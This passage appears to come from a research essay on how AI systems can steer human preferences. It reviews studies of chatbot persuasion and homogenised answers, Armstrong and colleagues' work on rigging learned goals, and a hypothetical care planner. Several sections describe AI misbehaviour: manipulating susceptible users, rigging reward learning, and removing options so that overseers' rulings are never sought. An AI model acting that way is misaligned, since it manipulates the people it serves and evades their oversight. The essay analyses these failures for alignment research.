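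Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which the AI can permanently change a person. An AI that adds up reward moment by moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average reward afterward is higher than any average available without the change. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time work roughly this way. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to letting the final Bob decide.

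They then compared eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximize.

| Whose judgment counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Locks in old views, and can still change the person |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still cause unwanted change |
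| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their wishes unchanged | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Designers must make a value judgment, and the AI can still change the person |
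| Every possible version of the person, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as its doing nothing | May permit only inaction |

Serving the original person may not be safe, as the example of Derek shows. Derek dreams of being a poet. An AI that serves only this original wish encourages him to become one, and he turns out to hate the life.

All eight notions either allow unwanted influence in some case or are too cautious to be much use. Better arithmetic would not fix this, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Diana is on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has energy. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two alike. A rule that protects Bob from conversion would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

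These toy cases prove that each notion can fail, but not how often. They also involve only one person at a time. Influence makes people more alike only if the same wish is the easiest to satisfy in all of them. That is plausible for the care planner, because clients who like the standard timetable are cheaper to serve. A video site, however, might do better by drawing one viewer into conspiracy theories and another into stamp collecting, which would make them less alike.

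### Ordinary conversations

The largest recent test of ordinary AI advice found that people's decisions converged, which few experts had expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each from a set of 30. The tasks included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and rating a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided some tasks on their own and others after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot built to resemble ChatGPT.

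Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the choice the person was already leaning toward. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. A second chatbot, told to make people feel confident in their leaning, had no significant effect on the gap.

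Conlon and Schwardmann measured human choices, which converged even though the researchers had not told the chatbot to bring people together. Some of this convergence looks like learning. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, and two people who err in opposite directions get closer when both improve. The gap between people's choices also closed more when the chatbot stated more facts. But it did not close significantly less on tasks without a correct answer, such as deciding how much to give a stranger. On those tasks, people may have noticed something they had overlooked or adopted the chatbot's taste, and their choices would look the same either way.

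People can also move in the same direction without getting closer to each other. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on other people's real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values. On the second of three dilemmas, some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

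Right after the conversation, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to their relations to others than the readers did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and all three models moved people in almost the same direction. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in people's values or advice, but with about 50 people per group they could have missed a small one.

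This effect on human opinion was also incidental. A temporary shift in opinion can still have lasting consequences if someone records the opinion before it shifts back. If the care planner asks about night visits at the end of a long chat, the recorded answer may be one the client would no longer give the next morning.

Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found no change in people's attitudes on four polarizing political issues after conversations with standard models. Versions instructed to be more flattering or more critical sometimes did shift attitudes.

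### Chatbots told to persuade

The effects can last much longer when someone instructs the chatbot to shift opinions in a particular direction. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. The participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was instructed to move their ratings toward the middle of the scale, lowering any above 5 and raising any below 5.

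Twenty-six participants gave ratings both above and below 5. Their low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Their high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The gap between the two averages therefore shrank from 4.3 to 2.3. Ratings did not change when a different chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

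The sample is small, and extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people give them a second time, though Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out as the explanation. They compared each person's judgments of different acts and did not test whether people became more like one another. A chatbot that treated everyone this way would probably make people's judgments more alike, because the strictest and most lenient judges would both move toward 5.

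A chatbot that always disagrees may change more minds than a balanced one. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The study had only 83 participants, and it counted changes of opinion but did not measure whether participants ended up agreeing more with each other.

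*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The leading commercial models of the time moved participants 8.6 to 11.8 points toward that position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial effect.

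Hackenburg and colleagues also rewarded persuasion directly. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models they tested. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a far larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

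Giving the models personal information about participants never added more than one point to the shift in opinion. A system would therefore not need to know much about each person to persuade thousands of them, since nearly the same arguments would work on everyone. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far average opinion moved, which doesn't show whether people's opinions became more alike. That would depend partly on who chooses the positions the models argue for. A single adviser that gives everyone the same argument would move the whole public in one direction, while rival campaigns with their own chatbots could cancel each other out or push people's opinions further apart.

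### Similar answers and borrowed words

Chatbots could also make people's opinions more alike by giving everyone similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that their answers are similar. The researchers gave language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

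In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that these scores lacked a fair comparison, because Jiang and colleagues had compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

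They also repeated the original team's main example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, and the rest made a wide range of less common comparisons. Across their tests, changing the prompt was enough to increase variety. Nobody had collected answers from people, so neither team could tell whether people would have been more original.

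*Argument Collapse* (2026) does compare models with humans, but on a different task. Across 195 New York Times debates, 65.3% of the main arguments in the human essays appeared only once in their debate, compared with 3.4% in language models' essays on the same questions. The models also took strong positions less often, in 63.4% of essays on yes-or-no questions, compared with 76.1% for the human writers.

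All three of these studies measured AI output, so they show what people would hear if they asked a chatbot, but not that people adopt the answers. The similarity seems to be a side effect of how developers build the models. If a system consulted several language models in place of a human panel, it might wrongly treat a question as settled because they agreed.

A model's ideas can enter what people say more directly when it helps them write. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people and analyzed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Writers often read the model's suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas, then developed those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. This evidence concerns what people write and how they write it.

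Earlier trials did test the writers' own opinions. Rahman and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote with an assistant that favored one side of a debate. Both their text and the attitudes they reported afterward leaned toward that side. Most did not notice the influence, and warnings did not prevent it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. The researchers had biased these assistants on purpose, so the results show that writers can be influenced, but not that everyday writing tools push them in any particular direction.

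AI writing help can also change which opinions other people hear, even if the writer's own view doesn't change. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared paragraphs that 1,501 people wrote themselves with AI-generated paragraphs that the same people had edited until the text matched their opinions. More than 10,000 readers then judged the writers from the text, and the AI help distorted the readers' impressions of them. A system that learned what its clients wanted from letters written this way could overestimate or underestimate how much they agreed with each other.

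### Opinions that return to their source

A chatbot that learns from its users and also advises them may repeat their own opinions back to them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modeled this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, many people and one AI are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private measurements and also listens to the AI, treating its opinion as independent evidence even though it is partly based on theirs. People therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI learns from this confidence and passes it back to them as further evidence, so the cycle repeats.

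Suppose the AI gives each of *n* users' opinions a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of *λ*₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost surely fails to reach the truth when

*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough. For the care planner's 10,000 clients, the figure would be 0.01, although the researchers caution that people usually trust each individual source less as groups grow. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the correct value. They also end up agreeing when the product is above 1, so agreement alone is not evidence that they have learned the truth rather than locked in a mistake.

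The model may be too optimistic when applied to value questions. The people in it have a chance to correct the AI because they keep taking new measurements of something real, but nobody can measure whether a frail woman should be free to spend the night alone.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on topics from an online debate forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The simulation measured AI output, not human opinion, and the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority.

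The team analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in variety also turned downward at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed very active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

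The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. The evidence comes from text that people wrote, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may not have changed their religion. If the loop did cause the decline, the decline was a side effect, since the developers trained the models to satisfy users and not to make them agree with one another.

Training did reward influence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024), where models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users. The models are now old, but the result is still relevant to steering because a system can reduce the number of hard cases without influencing everyone. The care planner could cut its panel's caseload from 600 to 40 by changing the minds of 560 of its 10,000 clients. The other 94% would notice nothing, and the change could easily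 go undetected in a survey of average opinion.

### A machine for finding common ground

An AI system can also be openly designed to bring people together. Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to draft statements that a divided group could accept. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains, participants first write their opinions. One language model turns these into candidate statements, and another predicts how strongly people will endorse them. The participants criticize the result, and the system revises it.

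Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred its statements. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that these statements were also rated higher than those of human mediators. The groups ended up less divided. These results are evidence about human opinion, and the design explicitly rewards endorsement.

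Such a statement can be widely endorsed without being useful. Everyone in a dispute about night visits would probably endorse "Carers should keep clients safe and respect their wishes", but that wouldn't settle the dispute. If the group endorsed "clients may refuse night visits once a nurse has explained the risk", the result would be close to a ruling. Through this process, people would answer the disputed question, whereas steering keeps it from coming up.

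It also matters whether people have to change their beliefs. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. On this definition, the woman who refuses night visits could accept the group's rule and still think that most people worry too much about falls. Her disagreement would still be there if someone wanted to reopen the question, whereas the care planner's daily persuasion would remove it.

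Even open mediation has drawn objections. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's (2025) argument that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own views. According to Volpe, Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform participants and looks only for common ground among people who are supposed to be informed already. If they are not, they may converge on a shared mistake. Another tool, Pol.is, avoids some of the pressure toward consensus by having people vote on each other's statements and then mapping where they disagree.

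There is a reasonable case for accepting convergence when people know that the system is looking for agreement, have the relevant facts and can dissent on the record. The case would be stronger if their agreement lasted after they had time to think it over. It also matters whether the mediator benefits from agreement. A care planner that ran the discussion itself would have fewer rulings to make later if its clients agreed, giving it an incentive to favor agreement over an accurate account of their views.

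Even a well-run discussion can misrepresent people who don't join it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation run with AI, especially if they were skeptical of the technology. Suppose 30 of 100 clients distrust AI, and 20 of those 30 oppose night visits, compared with 10 of the other 70. Overall, 30% are opposed. If all the clients who distrust AI stay away, only 14% of participants are opposed, although nobody has changed their mind.

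## Telling steering from legitimate uncertainty reduction

The woman who refused night visits might come to accept them because a nurse explained the danger of falls, or because the care planner was warmer to her on evenings when she sounded agreeable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering would not separate the two cases, because the woman herself changes in both.

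Philosophers often draw the line by whether new information caused the change in preference. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish preferences that change because we learn something about the world from preferences that change fundamentally, without new information about anything we already wanted. This distinction helps with the nurse, but it helps less with a planner that tells the woman only true things about falls and never mentions how badly some people sleep when strangers walk in at night.

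Other tests are based on what the system could gain from the change, how the change came about, or what people can still do about it. None of these tests is enough on its own.

### Learning that the learner cannot push

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) make the most precise proposal in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximize it. If such an agent learns from people's answers, those answers determine how high it can score, so it has an incentive to influence them.

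A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy of the agent changes the goal it expects to learn. Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent does and sees, and let *M*(*h*) be the mix of goals the agent ends up with after *h*, each weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if the average

Σ*ₕ* P(*h* | *π*) × *M*(*h*)

is the same for every policy *π*, at the start and at every later point.

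Ordinary evidence already works this way. In the example of the man who wants to keep his gas stove, the planner thought the panel was 60% likely to approve. A nurse's opinion might raise that to 80% or lower it to 40%, and if both are equally likely, the average is still 60%. But suppose the planner can pick a nurse it knows will say yes, and its program then sets the figure to 80%. The expected figure is already 80% before she answers. The planner learns nothing from her answer, but its goal changes anyway.

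The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. If *μ* stands for a way the world might be, the probability of a goal *R* must have the form

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ*_μ_* P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*)

The last term represents what the agent has learned about which world it is in. The term before it gives the right goal for that world, and the agent's actions cannot change that term. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

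### A child who can ask either parent

The paper's running example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. A would-be banker can earn a reward of 10, and a would-be doctor only 1. Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the child expects | Result | Reason |
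|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Both parents report the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whomever the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

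A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother carries an extra penalty of 1, asking her is worse for a future banker and a future doctor alike. The child asks her anyway, because her answer leads to a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while the father's leads to a reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that plans optimally never makes such a sacrifice if its process is unriggable.

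They also put the example on a small grid and trained agents by Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies just north and a stethoscope just south. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that has asked nobody counts both careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers took the mother's answer as correct and compared this standard agent with one that aims for whatever the mother would say.

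| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Agent that aims for the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
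| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Even when the standard agent can predict with certainty that the mother will say "banker", it still walks over to ask her, because its program counts only answers it has received. The detour lowers its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent foresees the answer and stays away from them. As long as it doesn't ask, it gets half credit for the money, so it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct goal, it has earned nothing and lost 0.1 for the step. This is the result closest to steering, and it violates the unriggable condition because the expected goal depends on the agent's policy. Asking would make the goal "doctor" for certain, while not asking leaves it split.

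These agents faced only 36 possible states, and the researchers chose the parents' answers. The experiments show that a working learner behaves as the mathematics predicts, but they don't show how often a larger system would behave this way.

### A reversed chess game and a sealed envelope

An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse everything it learns. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and earns a point if white wins, or plays as black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. Each reward has a one-half chance with or without the swap, so the process is still unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The care planner could do something similar by switching two clients'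 files before a hearing. The expected number of approvals might stay the same, but each client would get the other's ruling.

An uninfluenceable process rules this out, and Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to build one from any learning process. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal. An agent told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. But if the agent is told to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, writing in the envelope is useless, because doing so reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

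The general version fixes a default policy and defines the right goal as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. A default of walking to the father would have been just as uninfluenceable and would sometimes have given the opposite career. The construction prevents the agent from influencing the goal but doesn't show that the designers chose the right default.

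It is also hard to make a learning process unriggable while letting people change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that designers would have to decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The difficulty is worse for questions that people have to settle by arguing, as they did with brain death, because an AI that took part would influence the outcome even if it behaved honestly.

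### A question that never comes up

Both conditions concern which answer the agent learns. Neither says whether the question will arise.

An agent must choose between options A and B and considers two reward functions equally likely. Both give 3 for A. For B, one gives 10 and the other gives −10. The agent's designers require it to ask for a ruling whenever B is available, and each ruling reduces its reward by 4. If it asks, it can choose B when B is good and A otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, or 2.5 after subtracting 4 for the ruling. It can instead remove B, which reduces its reward by 0.3, and take A. That gives it 2.7, so it removes B.

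This agent passes both tests. If it asks, it is equally likely to become certain of either reward function, so its beliefs average fifty-fifty. If it abolishes B, its beliefs stay at fifty-fifty. The right reward function is a fact about people that the agent does not change. The envelope construction would not help, since finding out what people would have said still reduces the agent's reward by 4.

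Suppose the real burden of a ruling on everyone involved is 1, and the designers penalized the agent 4 for each request to stop it from bothering the staff.

| Policy | Value to the agent | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then choose | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Abolish B and take A | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Take A without asking and leave B alone (forbidden) | 3 | 3 |

People end up 2.8 worse off than if the agent had asked. Nobody misled them or pressured them for an answer. The agent would have asked if the charge for asking had been below 3.8.

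The requirement to ask is part of the reason the agent abolishes B. Without it, the agent would take A for 3 and have no reason to give up 0.3 to abolish B. Someone added the rule as a safeguard, but it leaves the agent worse off when B exists. Dropping the rule would save B, but with a charge of 4 for asking, the agent would still never find out that B might be worth 10.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a formula for whether an AI assistant should ask a question: the expected value after the answer, minus the value of acting now, minus the cost of asking. With the charge of 4, this is 6.5 − 3 − 4 = −0.5, and with the real cost of 1, it is 2.5. Once B is gone, a ruling is worth nothing, so an auditor who applied the formula then would conclude that the agent was right not to ask.

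One could try to repair this by adding a matching condition on questions, that no policy may change which questions the agent expects to arise. This would forbid abolishing B, but it would also forbid installing a smoke alarm, because fewer fires mean fewer hard decisions about who may cook. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what people think of the change and why the system made it.

### Before, after and in full knowledge

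People might endorse a change beforehand, afterwards, or once they know why it happened, and these can give three different verdicts.

Requiring endorsement beforehand would protect Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, from conversion to conspiracy theories, but it would also block Diana's exercise trainer.

People may endorse a change afterwards only because their wants have adjusted to it. The social theorist Jon Elster calls such wants *adaptive preferences*, and in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) he illustrates them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. By his own account, the fox loses nothing when he is excluded from the grapes, but he holds that opinion only because he expected to be excluded. Elster asks why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies wants when those wants may come from "a process that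 preempts the choice". Similarly, a year after the planner removes his stove, the man with a failing memory may say that he never cared much for gas, and he would count as content in a satisfaction survey.

Adapting to one's circumstances is not always a failure. Elster contrasts the fox with someone who recognizes the limits of her situation and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy, which he calls character planning. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) asks what separates the two. Both are causal processes, so that can't be the difference. The difference also can't be that the fox's adaptation is unconscious, since hunger is unconscious too and nobody objects to it. A third suggestion is that character planning follows a person's higher-order preferences, meaning her preferences about what to want. But a woman brought up to be an obedient wife may want to have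 only obedient wants, and that wish can itself be an adaptation to having few options.

Colburn's own answer is *covert influence*. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she is unaware of it. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, so that the audience leaves wanting ice cream. Someone who learns about the frames may still want some, but for reasons of her own, or she may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference that she sincerely holds.

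This suggests testing the planner by telling the woman that it was friendlier on evenings when she sounded agreeable, and that each refusal would have meant a hearing for it. If she says that she sleeps better now and wants the visits to continue, the preference has become her own. If she feels tricked and cancels them, the planner had not learned what she wanted. The nurse's explanation passes this test because it works just as well when the woman knows why the nurse gave it.

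The test is weaker where a person's judgment has changed along with her wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real conversations with chatbots, counts a change the AI makes to someone's sense of right and wrong as a distortion if it does not reflect her authentic values. This includes cases where she adopts the AI's confident moral verdicts without questioning them. A reader of the transcript can often see whether she argued back, but her authentic values are much harder to see, particularly if she has talked to the same system every day for years.

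Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore combine endorsement with other limits. They judge endorsement from the person's state at the end of the period, which by itself would approve of converting Bob. So they also cap how far the system may move a person from where a baseline policy *π*₀ would have left her. If *θₜ* is her state at time *t*, the gap is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[*θₜ* | *π*], E[*θₜ* | *π*₀])

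where *d* is a measure of distance. One limit applies to the gap at any single time, and another to the sum of the gaps. If the woman's willingness to have night visits would have stayed at 40 out of 100 with a human carer, and the planner's conversations bring it to 45, 50 and 55 over three months, the gaps are 5, 10 and 15. With a limit of 12 for any month and 25 in total, the planner breaches both in the third month.

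Kanwal and Tran add that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and that it should favor keeping people's options open when it is unsure what they want. The second requirement is a direct reason not to abolish B. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline to designers, and describe these choices as partly moral. In education, for example, the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

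### Legitimate changes of value

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann judges a change of values by how it came about rather than by whether the new values are good. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change.

Ammann's example is three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts, and slowly starts to enjoy it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a recommender system puts on and is obsessed with jazz a few weeks later. The love of jazz is the same in all three. Ammann looks at how far each person directed the change, and whether they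 could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have, Elsa mostly could not, and Finley falls somewhere in between, since nobody forced the videos on them, but the company chose them for its own reasons and they may have been hard to switch off. Ammann offers this only as a starting point.

A commenter objected that some good changes don't allow for reconsidering partway through, just as it can be dangerous to stop halfway across a rope bridge. Ammann agreed that her criterion has a drawback, since it would usually forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, but she thought that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

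She also holds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes of value, which is relevant to narrowing and standardizing. The planner's fixed timetable could prevent such a change without altering anyone's present wishes. A man who has lived by it since he became frail may never discover that he likes to cook at midnight. Surveys of his opinions would not reveal this, because they can only detect changes that occurred.

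To tell steering from legitimate uncertainty reduction, an observer has to know how a preference came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, an AI should ideally follow the legitimate shifts and might ignore the others, but that it cannot tell them apart without understanding what caused them.

### Ready-made values

Sometimes something has gone wrong even though people endorse a change both before and after it happens, with full knowledge of it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who skipped the opera and canceled dinners because they had not reached their fitness trackers' step goals.

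*Value capture*, as he defines it, begins with a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. She finds an explicit version of them in her surroundings, typically simplified or turned into a number, and comes to base her decisions mainly on that version without adapting it. His main example is a magazine's ranking of American law schools. The schools had different missions, and students used to choose among them by asking themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most students tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

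The planner could bring this about without persuading anyone. It might send each client a daily comfort score based on room temperature, hours of sleep and days since the last fall. Clients like the score, and their daughters ask about it on the phone. After some months, the woman who falls often no longer asks herself whether being left alone is worth the risk, because night visits raise her score by six points. She now accepts the answer derived from the objective, so the situation counts as covered.

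Nguyen does not think borrowed measures are always harmful. Someone who counts her steps for a few months and then asks whether she feels better is using the number as a tool. Value capture happens when she stops checking the number against what she originally wanted. She may not notice, because she can still describe her values in the old words while judging each day by the number.

He argues that the harm lies in the content of the values, which suit an institution that has to count things rather than the particular person, so consent doesn't remove it. He compares this consent to clicking "agree" on a phone's license terms, where the customer accepts the whole package and has no say over the details. He also says that capture can sometimes be worthwhile despite the harm, since a clear target gets people to be more active.

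Groups are vulnerable too. Nguyen describes how governments became preoccupied with their rank in the United Nations' Human Development Index, although the committee behind it had warned loudly that the number was a gross simplification. The panel of nurses, relatives and older people could likewise begin to decide cases by their effect on the comfort score. It would then soon have little to discuss, and the planner could predict its rulings without asking.

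### Undoing the change and leaving the question to others

The more a system shapes what people want, the less their later approval counts as evidence in its favor. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) concludes from this that such a system must meet stricter requirements, including disclosure, reversibility and the chance for people to contest what it does.

A change will be reversed only if it physically can be and someone wants it to be. An engineer can reconnect a gas pipe in a day, but if the clients have adapted to being without it, nobody will ask. A change that is easy to undo may therefore last as long as an irreversible one.

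Another test is whether other people can still raise the question. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people must be able to challenge consequential decisions through recognized procedures, and that without such procedures, an AI's decision can lack legitimacy even when it is technically correct. Only this test catches the case of the injured driver whose insurer paid her in full. She could endorse the deal beforehand, afterwards and with knowledge of the motive, but nobody asked the other claimants.

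### If asking were free

Another way to tell where the gain comes from is to check whether the change would still be worth making if a ruling had zero cost and everything else stayed the same. For the agent with options A and B, asking would then be worth 6.5 and abolishing B only 2.7, so the agent would leave B alone. Its only reason for abolishing B was therefore to avoid the question.

The same calculation works when motives are mixed. Suppose replacing gas stoves costs 900, prevents 1,000 in fire losses and saves 400 on rulings. The planner gains 500 and would still gain 100 if rulings were free, so the change is worth making for safety alone. If it prevented only 600 in fire losses, the planner would gain 100 but would lose 300 if rulings were free, so the change would be worth making only because it saves on rulings. The records would describe a fire-safety program in both cases.

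This test misses agents that avoid a question because they dislike the likely answer. The agent on the grid would stay away from its parents even if asking took no time, because it would lose the money if they answered "doctor". The unriggable condition catches that agent but misses the one that abolishes B, so a designer would need both the condition and this test.

A change that fails the test is not necessarily wrong. The panel's time matters, and its members might reasonably say they have heard enough about stoves and that the planner should fit electric ones everywhere unless a client objects. The only reason for the change would then be to save their time, but it would be legitimate because they would have ruled on the whole class of cases.

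Passing the test doesn't prove that a change is harmless either. If the planner gets a discount for buying three standard packages in bulk, offering only those would be worthwhile even with free rulings, and clients would lose just as much.

### A safety valve, a meeting and three packages

Three cases show how much the tests agree. In the first, a city council requires a valve that keeps bathwater from scalding people. In the second, clients meet to discuss night visits and agree that anyone may refuse the visits once a nurse has explained the risk. The third is the planner's list of three care packages.

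| Test | Safety valve | Meeting | Three packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can push the answer | Passes | May fail | Passes |
| Endorsed beforehand | By most people | The procedure, yes | Not by clients with unusual wishes |
| Endorsed afterwards | By most people | Yes | Often, once clients adapt |
| Endorsed knowing the motive | Yes | If whoever runs it gains nothing from agreement | Probably not |
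| Reversible | With a plumber | By another meeting | On paper |
| Open to others | If the council hears objections | If it records dissent | No |
| Worthwhile if rulings were free | Yes | Yes | Only for any bulk discount |

The valve that limits bathwater temperature looks legitimate because its benefit is fewer burns. People who love very hot baths lose something, but they know what they have lost and which council to complain to.

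The first row is surprising because the packages pass the formal test, since they influence nobody's answer, while an honest meeting may fail it. What people conclude can depend on who speaks first and which facts the organizer hands out, so an AI that ran the discussion, as Google DeepMind's mediation system does, could affect the result. Making the process uninfluenceable would mean acting on what the clients would have said under some fixed default, and if that default is no discussion, this defeats the purpose of holding one. But the meeting does better in the other rows. It also produces a ruling, so the clients have answered the question rather than just stopped asking it.

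Most of the evidence a manager would see about the packages is favorable. Clients choose freely from the list and say they are satisfied, and adding a fourth package would take an afternoon. The failures show up only when someone tells clients why the list has three items, or looks for a case another client could bring.

### Where the tests disagree

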